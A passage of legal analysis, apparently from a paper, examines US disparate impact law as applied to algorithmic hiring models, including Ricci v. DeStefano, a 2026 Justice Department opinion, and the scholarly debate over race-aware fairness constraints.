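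In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules on how disparate impact works under the state's own statute in areas such as employment, housing and lending. The rules cover automated tools. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for such a group. The Illinois provision does not explicitly include a business necessity defence, so the courts may have to decide whether an accurate model with unequal effects can be justified. Colorado instead passed a law written specifically for AI.

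New York City imposes the most direct duty to examine outcomes. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool covered by the city's law must have an independent auditor calculate selection rates, or comparable scoring rates, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit must have been done within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. For the original model in the hiring example, the summary would list a ratio of 0.5. The city sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish that figure and keep using the model, but every rejected applicant from group B would then have the statistic needed to begin a Title VII claim.

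## When correcting an outcome is itself discrimination

If an employer discovers that its hiring model selects group B at half of group A's rate and keeps the model, rejected applicants from B can sue for disparate impact. If it replaces the model because of those figures, applicants from A who lose interviews can sue for disparate treatment. The main authority on this problem is the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where the timing of the employer's action mattered a great deal. The Justice Department now argues that the pressure to make such corrections is unconstitutional.

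### The New Haven exams

In late 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consultancy $100,000 to design them. The consultants interviewed officers, rode along with them and surveyed most of them about their work. They included a disproportionate number of minority firefighters in this research so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. The written exam had 100 questions, and the city's contract with the union required it to count for 60% of the score. Assessors from outside the state, two thirds of them from minority groups, marked an oral exam that counted for the rest.

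Candidates had three months to study. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, said he spent more than $1,000 buying the materials and paying a neighbour to record them, and studied 8 to 13 hours a day.

For each vacancy, the city had to choose from the three highest scorers, so a candidate could pass and still have no chance of immediate promotion:

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took lieutenant exam | 43 | 19 | 15 |
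| Passed | 25 (58.1%) | 6 (31.6%) | 3 (20%) |
| Eligible for the 8 vacancies | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Took captain exam | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Passed | 16 (64%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| Eligible for the 7 vacancies | 7 | 0 | 2 |

Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used these results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The city discarded the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted then sued.

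### A strong basis in evidence

Five of the nine justices ruled against the city. The trial judge had reasoned that wanting to avoid a test with unequal effects is not discriminatory intent. The majority replied that this confused the city's aim with its conduct. In their view, the city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, so it had acted because of race, however good its motive. The city had discarded everyone's results, whatever their race, but that did not change the majority's conclusion.

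The remaining question was whether fear of a disparate impact claim could excuse the decision. The firefighters argued that it never could, or that it could only if the employer was actually breaking the law. The city argued that good faith was enough. The Supreme Court rejected all three positions. Congress had prohibited both kinds of discrimination, and employers who had to be certain of a violation before acting would hardly ever correct anything voluntarily, while a good-faith test would encourage them to discard sound exams until they got the racial balance they wanted. The Court therefore borrowed a standard from constitutional cases about remedies for past discrimination. The employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would be liable for disparate impact if it did not act.

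New Haven did not have strong evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact claim. Black candidates passed the lieutenant exam at 54% of the white rate, a disparity close to the hiring model's. That was enough to begin a claim, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unjustified or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. It had never asked for the validity report provided for in its contract with the consultants. Counting the oral exam for 70% of the score would have made three Black candidates eligible, but nobody had shown that this would identify good officers equally well. Rounding scores to whole numbers would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible, but the Court held that rounding after seeing the results would have violated section 703(l), which bans adjusting test scores by race.

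Justice Samuel Alito added that even good evidence would not protect an employer who used it as a pretext. He quoted an email in which the mayor's aide reminded officials not to reveal that they already opposed the results, because they had to "deliberate and arrive there". The four dissenting justices would have required only good cause to think the exams could not be justified.

The majority gave employers more freedom before a test takes place. An employer may consider how to design a test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity, and may invite comments on its fairness. The Court spoke approvingly of New Haven's process up to the exams.

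It also suggested that an employer who kept valid results would have a defence if the other side sued. But when Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, challenged the 60% weighting, the federal appeals court in New York allowed his disparate impact claim to proceed in *Briscoe v. City of New Haven* (2011).

### Correcting the hiring model before and after scoring

Suppose the developer tests the original model and the alternative on past records. Both find 160 qualified people, and the developer chooses the alternative because its ratio of selection rates is 0.72, compared with 0.5 for the original. No current applicant has a score yet, so this choice falls within the design stage that *Ricci* left open.

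Choosing between finished models by their racial disparities still carries some legal risk. New Haven's consultants tried to make the exam questions reflect the whole workforce's experience of the job, but they did not write two exams and pick the one with the smaller racial disparity. A challenger could argue that the developer did the equivalent with its models. The developer's best answer is that Title VII makes employers liable for refusing an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity, so it must allow them to look for one and adopt it.

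Now suppose the employer has already scored its 1,000 applicants with the original model, notices the disparity and scores them again with the alternative. At least 15 people from A lose interviews, which puts them in much the same position as the New Haven firefighters. The employer needs strong evidence that using the first list would have been illegal. A ratio of 0.5 is not enough, and the 160 qualified people on the list suggest that the model is job-related. The alternative model is better evidence than anything New Haven had, if it performs as well on people whose records the developer did not use to build it. But under the ruling on rounding, a new model that changes existing scores for racial reasons may still violate section 703(l).

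The same reasoning weakens *Hayden* as a precedent for employers, because the county in that case chose which nine sections of its police exam to count after candidates had taken all 25.

The employer would lower the risk of a disparate treatment claim by finishing the current round with the original scores and using the alternative for the next one. The people in B whom the first model rejected could still bring a disparate impact claim. If the employer finds a fault unrelated to race, such as a program that misread the dates on some CVs, it can correct the scores without relying on *Ricci*'s exception. This should be true even if it found the fault while investigating a racial gap, as long as it would have made the same correction whoever benefited.

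Title VII prohibits decisions made because of race, whether or not the applicant had relied on the original process. An employer would therefore have a weak defence to liability if it argued that changing a model's scores is less serious than what happened to the firefighters. It might point out that the Court emphasised the firefighters' effort and expectations, while an applicant who uploads a CV has not studied for months and probably has not been told how the model works.

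Richard Primus suggested in *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010) that *Ricci* could be read as a case about visible victims, meaning identifiable people whom the correction harmed. On that reading, changing a model during development is much easier to defend, since nobody yet knows who would have received an interview. The distinction is less stable for software, because anyone who keeps both versions of the model can run them on later applicants and identify who lost out from the change.

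### Results from a model that keeps changing

New Haven gave its exams once, so it was clear when the design stage had ended. But an employer may train a hiring model on new data every week while applications keep arriving. The nearest guidance in *Ricci* is that an employer may not invalidate results once it has established its process and made its criteria clear. For such a model, the most sensible equivalent of an exam result is the score of an identifiable applicant whose application is still open.

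Suppose an applicant from group A scores 46% on Friday, just above the 45% cutoff. Over the weekend the developer looks at the week's selection rates by race and increases λ, the weight of the fairness penalty. On Monday the new version gives her 43%. The developer has corrected her result, and *Ricci* would require a strong basis in evidence for doing so. For someone who first applies on Tuesday, the same change is closer to designing a test than to correcting a result. If the first applicant's score had fallen by the same amount because the developer added new performance records, race would not have been the reason, and she would have no claim under *Ricci*.

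Scores that a model gives to old records during testing are not results in this sense, because the employer has already decided those people's applications. An employer can also use selection rates from a completed round when designing the next one.

Software that automatically increases λ whenever the ratio among recent applicants falls below 0.8 is harder to classify. The developer wrote the rule before anyone applied, which looks like design. But each adjustment responds to the race of real applicants and changes the chances of others who are still waiting, so it seems closer to changing results. An employer can avoid most of these difficulties by using one fixed version of the model for each vacancy and applying corrections only to vacancies that open later.

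### Scalia's question

Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority in *Ricci* but wrote that the decision only postponed the harder question of whether disparate impact liability is compatible with equal protection at all. He argued that if keeping a test really would be unlawful, Title VII requires the employer to act on the racial results. In his view, since the government may not discriminate by race, it should not be able to order employers to do so.

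Scalia did not think it mattered that Title VII does not impose quotas. He argued that an employer who avoided a formal quota but designed its hiring to produce the same numbers would still discriminate, just "one step up the chain". This argument could undermine the majority's protection of the design stage, because a developer who picks the alternative model for its ratio also acts one step before any applicant receives a score.

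He considered defending the law by treating a disparity as evidence that helps to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. But he doubted that the statute fit this description, because an employer cannot escape liability by proving that its motives were innocent.

### The Justice Department's argument

In February 2026 the chair of the EEOC, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted them. The Office answered on 9 June that they were not. Its argument has five steps:

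1. The Constitution and Title VII guarantee equal treatment, not equal outcomes.
2. Nearly every job requirement disadvantages some protected group, so nearly every employer is exposed to a claim.
3. Employers protect themselves by watching racial results and acting on them. Even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.
4. The government may not compel or encourage private parties to discriminate by race unless it can satisfy strict scrutiny.
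5. Liability based on effects alone is therefore unconstitutional, and courts should read the statute more narrowly to avoid that result.

The Office also objects to the EEOC's 1978 guidelines on proving that a test is valid, which list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one common type of validation study. The guidelines require a study only if a test has an adverse impact, but an employer often cannot tell whether it does without comparing groups. The Office concludes that the guidelines bring race into nearly every hiring decision. By this reasoning, even the audit in design 2 is an example of the problem, although the Office does not claim that measuring selection rates is illegal.

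Its solution is to keep disparate impact as a way to detect practices with a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It proposes three limits and presents all of them as necessary.

The most far-reaching limit would let an employer prove business necessity by showing only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. The original hiring model would pass, and so might a much weaker one that found 60 qualified people where a random draw would find 52. Aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements would be presumed job-related, though the Supreme Court rejected both in *Griggs*. The Office answers that Duke Power's history suggested intentional discrimination. That may be true, but the Court ruled against the company while leaving in place the finding that it had not intended to discriminate. The proposed test is even more lenient than the one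 in *Wards Cove*, which required a practice to serve the employer's goals in a significant way and which Congress set out to replace in 1991.

The Office would also require claimants to offer strict proof that the practice itself, and not outside factors, caused the disparity. Much of this is already law, and a model's effect on selection rates is usually easy to calculate. But a strict version could still narrow a claim. Even a perfect model would select 30% of A and 20% of B, a ratio of 0.67, so the employer could say that its model caused only the further drop to 0.5. The Office does not discuss the statutory exception for decision processes whose parts cannot be separated, which could matter a great deal for learned models.

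Finally, the claimant would have to prove that an alternative serves the employer equally well, including on cost. If that were reasonably debatable, the employer would win. The alternative hiring model finds the same number of qualified people, but 12 fewer from A and 12 more from B. The employer could question whether the model would do as well next year or whether retraining was worth the expense. Employers could raise similar doubts about almost any model.

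These limits would also apply to claims by majority groups. If a developer increased λ until the model selected A at a much lower rate than B, applicants from A could sue for disparate impact. The Office says that wanting diversity would not be a defence.

### The use of Louisiana v. Callais

The Office relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court case about voting, for its narrower reading. Since 1982, section 2 of the Voting Rights Act has covered electoral rules that result in a racial group having less opportunity than others to elect its preferred candidates. A federal judge found that Louisiana had probably violated section 2 by drawing only one Black-majority district out of six. The state drew a second, and other voters challenged the new map. The Court held, six to three, that the state had discriminated by race without a compelling reason, because section 2,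 properly understood, had not required the second district.

The Office reports several parts of the judgment accurately. The Court said that section 2 creates liability only where there is a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and it chose that reading partly to avoid a constitutional problem. It also required challengers to produce a map that meets all the state's legitimate aims just as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* summarises the holding in similar terms.

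The Court's sentence about inference begins by saying that section 2 "does not demand a finding of intentional discrimination", but the Office leaves that part out. The Office cites the dissenting justices for the view that the new burden resembles proof of intent, a description the majority rejected. The dissenters may be right about the practical effect. Just Security's *Callais Kills Voting Rights Act*, which condemns the judgment, also says that the judgment reduces section 2 to a ban on purposeful discrimination.

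A more serious difficulty is that the Supreme Court limited section 2 because Congress enacted it under the Fifteenth Amendment, which prohibits only purposeful racial discrimination in voting. Title VII applies to private employers under Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, which has no such limit. The Office therefore needs a separate reason to narrow Title VII, and it argues that the government is pressing employers to discriminate. It quotes *Callais* for the rule that strict scrutiny applies when race plays a role in a government actor's decision, then extends the rule to private employers by adding, in its own words, decisions made "at the behest of" a government actor.

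The Office uses other cases more loosely. It cites *Callais* as confirming that racial preferences cannot continue indefinitely, but the passage describes this as a question that an earlier case had left open. Knappenberger (2026) points out in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that, when quoting *Allen v. Milligan*, another voting case, the Office replaced references to vote dilution and the Voting Rights Act with references to disparate impact and Title VII. Brackets show the substitution, but *Allen* did not concern employment.

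But the Court also held in *Callais* that complying with section 2, properly understood, can be a compelling interest. A public employer could argue by analogy that complying with a suitably limited disparate impact rule may justify some race-conscious corrections.

One part of the judgment that the Office did not use could be more damaging to claims about AI. Challengers may not use race to draw their alternative maps, and a map drawn using race has no value as evidence. If courts applied this rule to hiring, a claimant could not rely on an alternative model trained with a penalty on the racial gap. She might have to generate many models without racial data and hope that one had a smaller gap.

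### Replies to the argument

The claim that Title VII guarantees only equal treatment fits the 1964 statute better than the current one. In 1991 Congress wrote the three-step test into the law, which is more than having "acquiesced" in *Griggs*, as the Office of Legal Counsel puts it. In *Ricci* the Court treated disparate impact as a second kind of discrimination that the statute expressly prohibits, and tried to give effect to both prohibitions. If disparate impact covered only likely cases of intent, prohibiting it would add little to the ban on intentional discrimination. The Office can reply that the Constitution prevails over any statute, but it then has to show that the statute forces employers to discriminate.

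Widespread disparities do not establish that employers must decide according to race to avoid liability. An employer with a justified practice is not liable, and New Haven could lawfully have used its exams in *Ricci*. The Office replies that the fear of a lawsuit is enough to change employers' behaviour. This is plausible, but the Office's main example is *Ricci*, and it gives no figures for how often employers respond to a disparity by deciding according to race instead of testing whether the requirement is justified or dropping it.

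An employer can often drop a requirement without favouring any group. When Duke Power required a high school diploma, about two thirds of white men in North Carolina did not have one, so dropping the requirement would have helped many of them too. Similarly, a developer who removes an input that does not help predict performance gives nobody an advantage for their race. This argument is weaker when two models are equally accurate and the developer chooses one only because its racial gap is smaller. Some people in group A will lose interviews as a result, and the Office would call that intentional discrimination. Defenders of the choice would say that the developer wanted to remove an unjustified disparity and accepted the losses in group A as a side effect.

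Title VII also protects against racial balancing. Employers need not give any group preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and section 703(l) forbids the most direct way of doing so. Scalia thought such provisions could not cure a law that still pushed employers towards the same result. Six years later, in *Inclusive Communities*, the Court upheld liability without proof of intent but imposed safeguards against quotas. It added that awareness of race does not automatically invalidate a policy that uses race-neutral tools. The decision is the best precedent against the Office's position, but it may not last, because only two of the five justices in the majority remain on the Court, and both dissented in *Callais*.

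The narrow reading also has a textual problem. Courts can avoid a constitutional question only by choosing a meaning that the statute's text reasonably allows. The Office takes from Scalia the idea that disparate impact is an evidentiary tool, but he doubted that Title VII could be read that way.

### The opinion's reception and reach

Early responses to the opinion have been predictably divided. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, presents the opinion as the start of the conflict that Scalia predicted. The Federalist's *DOJ Rejects Legal Theory That Pushed Employers Into DEI Quotas* (2026) defends the opinion, arguing that intentional discrimination remains illegal and that the Office rejected only the idea that statistical disparities alone prove racism. Asian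 Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC, a civil rights group, takes the opposite view in *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an explainer that urges employers to keep addressing practices with unequal effects that are not justified.

Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that the opinion is legal advice to the executive branch and that courts owe it no deference. Law firms disagree about which agencies it binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC. Lower courts must still apply the 1991 statute and the Supreme Court's existing decisions.

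The Justice Department's opinion could still considerably affect people who complain to the EEOC. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* predicts that they will find it harder to succeed. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reported that the agency withdrew two old guidance documents on 30 June, and that its former leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers. An employer could stop checking its tests and then lose to a private claimant. Title VII protects employers who rely in good faith on the EEOC's written interpretations, but not those who rely on a Justice Department opinion.

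The Office expressly excluded age discrimination from its argument because the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect classification. The argument therefore does not apply to the age claims of the more than 15,000 people in the Workday case. According to the lawyers de Kervor and Levine, the Office concluded in a second opinion, dated 12 June, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate impact claims.

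A private employer can raise the constitutional argument as a defence in any Title VII disparate impact case. The Supreme Court could therefore take up Scalia's question in an ordinary dispute over a hiring test or model, even if the federal government never brings another disparate impact case.

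## The dispute over algorithmic affirmative action

When the employer in the hiring example equalises selection rates, 30 applicants from group A lose their interviews. If the groups are racial, a court could find that the employer treated those applicants worse because of race and needs a special justification, or that they owed their interviews to a flawed model and had no right to keep them. In 2017 the law professor Anupam Chander called for "algorithmic affirmative action", meaning models that take race and sex into account to counteract discrimination in their data. Most scholars who took up the question want such models to be lawful, but they disagree about whether the models are affirmative action. The label matters because affirmative action is presumed unlawful until the employer justifies it, while merely removing a bias needs no justification.

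### Whether the 30 applicants had a claim

Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, treats a fairness constraint as discrimination unless the employer has a defence. His argument has four steps:

1. An employer that tells a program to pick good employees, subject to a limit on the racial gap, has made a human decision to take race into account.
2. Under *Ricci*, a good motive does not make that decision any less race-based.
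3. A programmer can switch off the constraint, run the program again on the same applicants and list the people it would have selected.
4. Anyone on that list whom the employer rejected lost the job because of race.

Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, replies that one should first ask whether the employer has discriminated at all:

1. A prediction problem has no single correct model, because developers choose the target, the data, the type of model and much else.
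2. An applicant therefore has no right to the result that one particular model would have given her.
3. The law forbids decisions against individuals because of race, but it does not forbid awareness of race.
4. Many steps to remove bias are therefore not discrimination, and the employer needs no special defence for them.

Kim relies partly on experiments by Emily Black and Matt Fredrickson, who found that removing one person's record from the training data changed the result for someone else surprisingly often. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) makes the related argument, about European law, that a model without any fairness constraint is not neutral either.

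The 30 applicants are easy to identify only if the employer uses separate cutoffs. Suppose it adds a fairness constraint (design 5) instead, and the new model also selects 120 people from A and 80 from B. Because the model scores everyone afresh, 45 of the 150 people originally selected from A might lose their places while 15 others from A gain one. In B, 8 people might lose places and 38 gain them. Bent's second run would then identify 53 people who lost places, including 8 from B, the group the constraint was meant to help. Kim argues that mixed effects like these make it harder to say that race decided anyone's result. But 30% of the people originally selected from A would lose their places, compared with 16% of those from B, so the burden would still fall mainly on A.

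Kim also objects that nobody knows which model the designers would have built if they had ignored race. This objection is strong when a developer has changed the data, the target and the type of model together. It is weaker for a constraint with a weight λ, since setting λ to zero gives a model that the developer could have released. Training involves chance, which complicates the comparison but doesn't make it meaningless. Suppose the developer trains the model 100 times without the constraint and 100 times with it, from different starting settings, and an applicant from A wins an interview in 60 runs without it but only 35 with it. The constraint clearly reduced her chances, although nobody can say for certain that she would have been selected without it.

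Kim answers that reduced chances are not a legal harm. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a man complained that his employer had advertised a post nationally to attract a more diverse field and then hired a woman. A federal appeals court held that having to compete with more qualified people did not count as an injury. The analogy is imperfect because that employer widened the competition but judged everyone by the same qualifications, whereas a fairness constraint changes how the model weighs them. The missing baseline is also less useful to employers than Kim suggests, because Title VII's motivating-factor rule requires the employer to prove that it would have rejected the claimant anyway, and uncertainty about other models makes that harder to prove.

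Kim's argument is most convincing when the developer can describe the flaw in a model without mentioning the gap between groups. If the assessors marked down good work from group B, an applicant from group A who benefited has no more right to that advantage than to a clerical error in her favour. Kim points to a neglected footnote in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), an admissions case, in which Justice Lewis Powell suggested that considering race only to cure "established inaccuracies in predicting academic performance" might not be a preference.

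The evidence that the original hiring model is flawed is mixed. The model misses a larger share of the qualified people in B than in A, but its selections are equally reliable in both groups. An employer trying to find more of the qualified people in B would have a job-related reason. If the employer objects only that B received too few interviews, Bent's description fits better.

### Bent's defence under Title VII

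Bent accepts that a constraint is discrimination, so he needs a defence for it. He doubts that many employers could use the defence in *Ricci*, which requires strong evidence that keeping the unconstrained model would be illegal, because a model built to predict good performance is arguably job-related and he assumes that a constraint always reduces accuracy. Later research on equally accurate models suggests that assumption is too pessimistic, and the alternative hiring model narrowed the gap without reducing accuracy.

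Bent relies instead on the affirmative action exception that the Supreme Court recognised in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). Kaiser Aluminum had reserved at least half of a training programme's places for Black workers. The arrangement was to last until their share of skilled jobs at the plant, then 1.83%, roughly matched their 39% share of the local workforce. Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, sued and lost. The Court took the same approach to sex in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). Under these cases, an employer's plan must respond to a "manifest imbalance" in traditionally segregated jobs. It must not harm other workers unnecessarily, for example by dismissing them, and must be temporary if it reserves a fixed number of places.

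A company with very few women in technical jobs could probably meet the first condition for a constraint based on sex, but an employer with a balanced workforce could not, even if its new model would select hardly any women. Bent would therefore also let an employer act if testing predicts a gap large enough to begin a disparate impact claim. He cites EEOC guidelines that permitted affirmative action when adverse impact was likely, whether or not the employer had an arguable defence.

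Under Bent's proposal, the hiring model's ratio of 0.5 would be enough to permit a correction, but so would the same ratio in a model that the employer could fully justify. The proposal would therefore turn a narrow exception into a general permission to correct large gaps. It would not cover corrections to existing results. Bent follows the distinction a federal appeals court drew in *United States v. Brennan* (2011), under which a procedure designed in advance for a whole class of people may be an affirmative action plan, while an employer that throws out existing results has to satisfy *Ricci*.

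Even a valid plan would not help if section 703(l) applied, and Bent's answer is that a model's predictions are not "employment related tests".

### Corrections tied to past discrimination

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, look for a constitutional justification, so their argument applies mainly to public bodies. They believed the university admissions cases left almost no room for race-conscious models, even before *SFFA*. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a system that gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 points out of 150. On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, it upheld a law school's policy of considering race without assigning it a number. Any weight a model gives to race is a number, so the model will always resemble the system in *Gratz*. Bent had compared fairness constraints to the policy in *Grutter* because race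 is only one factor among many. Ho and Xiang reject this defence because the system in *Gratz* also considered grades, test scores and several other factors.

Their alternative comes from cases on government contracts, where public bodies have used explicit numbers, such as a price advantage for minority-owned bidders. In the leading case, *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down Richmond's requirement that its main contractors pass at least 30% of the value of each contract to minority-owned businesses. About half of the city's population was Black, but minority-owned businesses had received less than 1% of its main construction contracts. The Court held that the city should have compared that figure with the minority-owned share of businesses qualified to do the work, and that discrimination in society at large could not justify the plan. But Justice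 Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion allowed a city to act on strong evidence of specific discrimination, including discrimination by local industry in which the city had been a "passive participant".

Ho and Xiang read these cases as allowing a public body to remedy discrimination for which it shares responsibility, and to state the remedy as a number if the evidence supports that number. They conclude that it may also build a numerical correction into a model, as long as the correction matches the documented harm.

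Suppose the employer in the hiring example is a state agency, and independent experts regrade its applicants' work and find that the agency's assessors failed 40 qualified people in group B because of race. B's true base rate is then 30%, the same as A's, and equal selection rates are a reasonable estimate of what fair ratings would have produced. If the experts find only 20 such people, B's true base rate is 25%, and equal selection rates would overcorrect. Such findings give developers a legal reason to choose one value of λ over another, which the technical literature mostly lacks.

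The cause of a gap can also determine whether a correction makes sense. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use a risk tool that treats men and women separately, because women are convicted again less often. Ho and Xiang point out that if judges have been more lenient towards women, part of this difference reflects that leniency, and a separate model for women would preserve the bias.

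Kim considers this route too narrow to be much use. Proof of past intentional discrimination is hard to find, and an agency that collects it is gathering evidence that could be used against it. Many faults also come from poor modelling choices unrelated to the agency's history. Ho and Xiang acknowledge that if an agency trains its model on a technology company's hiring records, the bias may come from the company, and the agency would struggle to establish its own responsibility. Their approach suits a public body with a well-documented history and good data, but few agencies that buy a model will have both.

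### Blind models, causes and side constraints

Harned and Wallach think that developers can avoid needing any such defence by giving a model race during training but not when it scores applicants. They reason that Title VII forbids the use of race in making a decision, and that such a model does not use race in that way. They conclude that training with racial data is lawful, much as an audit is, and call it a "Goldilocks" solution between complete blindness to race and open use of it.

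Their case against complete blindness starts with orchestra auditions. In the 1970s and 1980s, many orchestras hid musicians behind a screen. The judges could still see the musicians' shoes, so the orchestras extended the screen to the floor, and then laid carpet because the judges could hear the shoes too. Such measures can hide most of what reveals a musician's sex, but they work much less well on a model that has hundreds of facts about each applicant, because too many of those facts can act as proxies.

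However, a model can be unlawful even if it does not receive race when making predictions. Kim imagines a designer who uses racial data during training to find close proxies for a group, then trains the model to exclude that group. The finished model never receives anyone's race, but the exclusion is plainly illegal. A developer could build such a model by reversing the sign of the fairness penalty, so that training rewards a wider gap. Defending the ordinary penalty therefore requires more than showing that the finished model does not receive race. The developer's better motive is not enough, because courts do not excuse disparate treatment on that ground.

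In a later article of her own, *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021), Xiang wrote that courts tend to look for a protected attribute in the decision process, while computer scientists regard removing the attribute as a poor way to prevent bias. She feared that this mismatch could lead courts to approve biased models and condemn attempts to correct them.

Xiang proposed to bring the two approaches together through causal inference, a set of methods for estimating what would have happened if some fact had been different. Discrimination law already prohibits decisions made "because of" race. A developer who used racial data to cancel the influence of race on the training records could argue that this correction made the model's decisions depend less on race. But the developer first needs a theory of how race affects schooling, earlier jobs and ratings, a difficulty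 Bent also raises about causal measures of fairness. Two experts could defend different theories that lead to different corrections.

Nachbar (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, doubts that fairness should be a training goal. He borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a side constraint, a rule that limits how people pursue their goals without being a goal itself. Farmers, for example, must obey the law, but their goal is to produce food, and once they have complied they can concentrate on that. Nachbar argues that discrimination law similarly restricts the reasons for a decision and does not require employers to maximise equality. He concludes that altering a decision process to produce balanced outcomes is legally risky.

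The technical phrase "fairness constraint" is misleading here because the penalty in design 5 makes a smaller gap one of the goals of training. Nachbar's description fits disparate treatment better than disparate impact. Under disparate impact, unequal outcomes can require an employer to justify a practice, whatever the employer's reasons for adopting it. But even then, the employer has no duty to keep reducing the gap once its model is justified and there is no equally good alternative.

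Nachbar argues that rejecting an old model and adopting a new one are subject to different legal requirements. On this view, an employer could withdraw a hiring model because it produces unequal results, but would have to defend the replacement on its merits. Bent similarly distinguishes abandoning a biased model from repairing it with a race-aware constraint but, unlike Nachbar, thinks the affirmative action exception can justify the repair.

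### How the arguments apply to designs 3, 4 and 5

None of these scholars discusses the designs in exactly this form, so the table applies their reasoning to them:

| | Rebalance the data (design 3) | Change the target (design 4) | Add a fairness constraint (design 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent | Discrimination if race determines the adjustment, but defensible as affirmative action | Probably not discrimination | Discrimination, but defensible as affirmative action |
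| Ho and Xiang, on public bodies | Needs evidence of past discrimination if race determines the adjustment | Low risk unless the purpose is racial | Needs evidence of past discrimination |
| Kim | Lawful if it repairs faulty data | Lawful | Uncertain, and doubtful if the aim is equal selection rates |
| Nachbar | Depends on the reason for the new data | Lawful if the new target serves the employer's goal | Doubtful if the aim is a balanced outcome |
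| Harned and Wallach | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

Changing the target is the least controversial design. Kim's main example is a model that predicted patients' medical costs to choose who should receive extra care. Black patients had used less health care than white patients with the same needs, so a Black patient was typically sicker than a white patient with the same score. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues changed the target from cost to chronic illness, which substantially reduced the disparity, and the model predicted about as well as before. A developer could defend that change on grounds unrelated to race, because cost is a poor measure of illness. The defence would be weaker if the developer had tried ten equally sensible targets and kept the one with the smallest racial gap.

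Design 3 covers practices that deserve different treatment. Kim considers it lawful to collect more records from a group that the data underrepresents, which can make the model more accurate for that group. She also considers it lawful to remove ratings in which supervisors consistently mark Black employees down despite equal productivity. But rebalancing gives qualified people in B extra weight that the developer calculates from group membership, and this corrects no particular error. Unless the employer has evidence that its assessors overlooked qualified people in B, the weights are hard to distinguish from a penalty on the gap.

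The scholars disagree most about design 5. Harned and Wallach would allow it because the finished model does not take race as an input, but Kim thinks this should not decide the question. She suggests that a constraint is harder to defend the more it seems intended to produce proportional results for their own sake, and easier to defend when the designers can give substantive reasons for their choices, such as that a variable they removed was unreliable or reflected past discrimination. An automatic penalty on the gap in selection rates gives them no such reason, because it reduces the influence of reliable and unreliable variables alike.

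Bent suggests another possible defence in a footnote, which is that an employer could describe a group constraint as a very fast version of ordinary testing. In ordinary testing, the employer tries a race-neutral model, checks it against the four-fifths rule, and moves on to another if it fails. Bent warns that this defence invites comparison with a quota. The defence also creates a problem for anyone who would allow a search among finished models but forbid a penalty. A developer who trains 500 models without racial data and keeps the one with the smallest gap may end up with nearly the same model as a developer who used a penalty. Both wanted a smaller gap, so a rule based on purpose would have to treat them alike. The developer who searched has one advantage, because she can say she was looking for a less discriminatory alternative that Title VII might require her to adopt.

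### What SFFA changed

The Supreme Court decided *SFFA* in June 2023, after the five works compared in the table appeared. The 2023 survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* describes affirmative action law as in flux after the decision, and with it the legality of bias mitigation in hiring models.

The ruling confirmed Ho and Xiang's pessimism about admissions, because the Court rejected even the unquantified use of race that it had allowed in *Grutter*. It kept an exception for remedying specific, identified discrimination, so their alternative remains available in principle, but lower courts have made it harder to use. In *Ultima Services Corp. v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2023), a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that a contracting programme could not constitutionally presume members of certain racial groups to be socially disadvantaged, partly because the government had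 not tied the presumption to specific past discrimination. In 2025 the Department of Transportation removed similar presumptions from its own programme. Ho and Xiang had warned that the law on contracting was unstable and that a stricter approach could undermine their argument.

*SFFA* weakened Bent's constitutional argument more, because he had relied on the resemblance to *Grutter* and had counted diversity in higher education as one of only two interests that the Court definitely accepted as compelling. His Title VII argument survives because *SFFA* did not overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*, but it is vulnerable. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote in *SFFA* that Title VI and Title VII both guarantee individual equality without regard to race, a reading that is hard to reconcile with reserving half of a training programme for Black workers. The unanimous decision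 in *Ames* also supports that reading.

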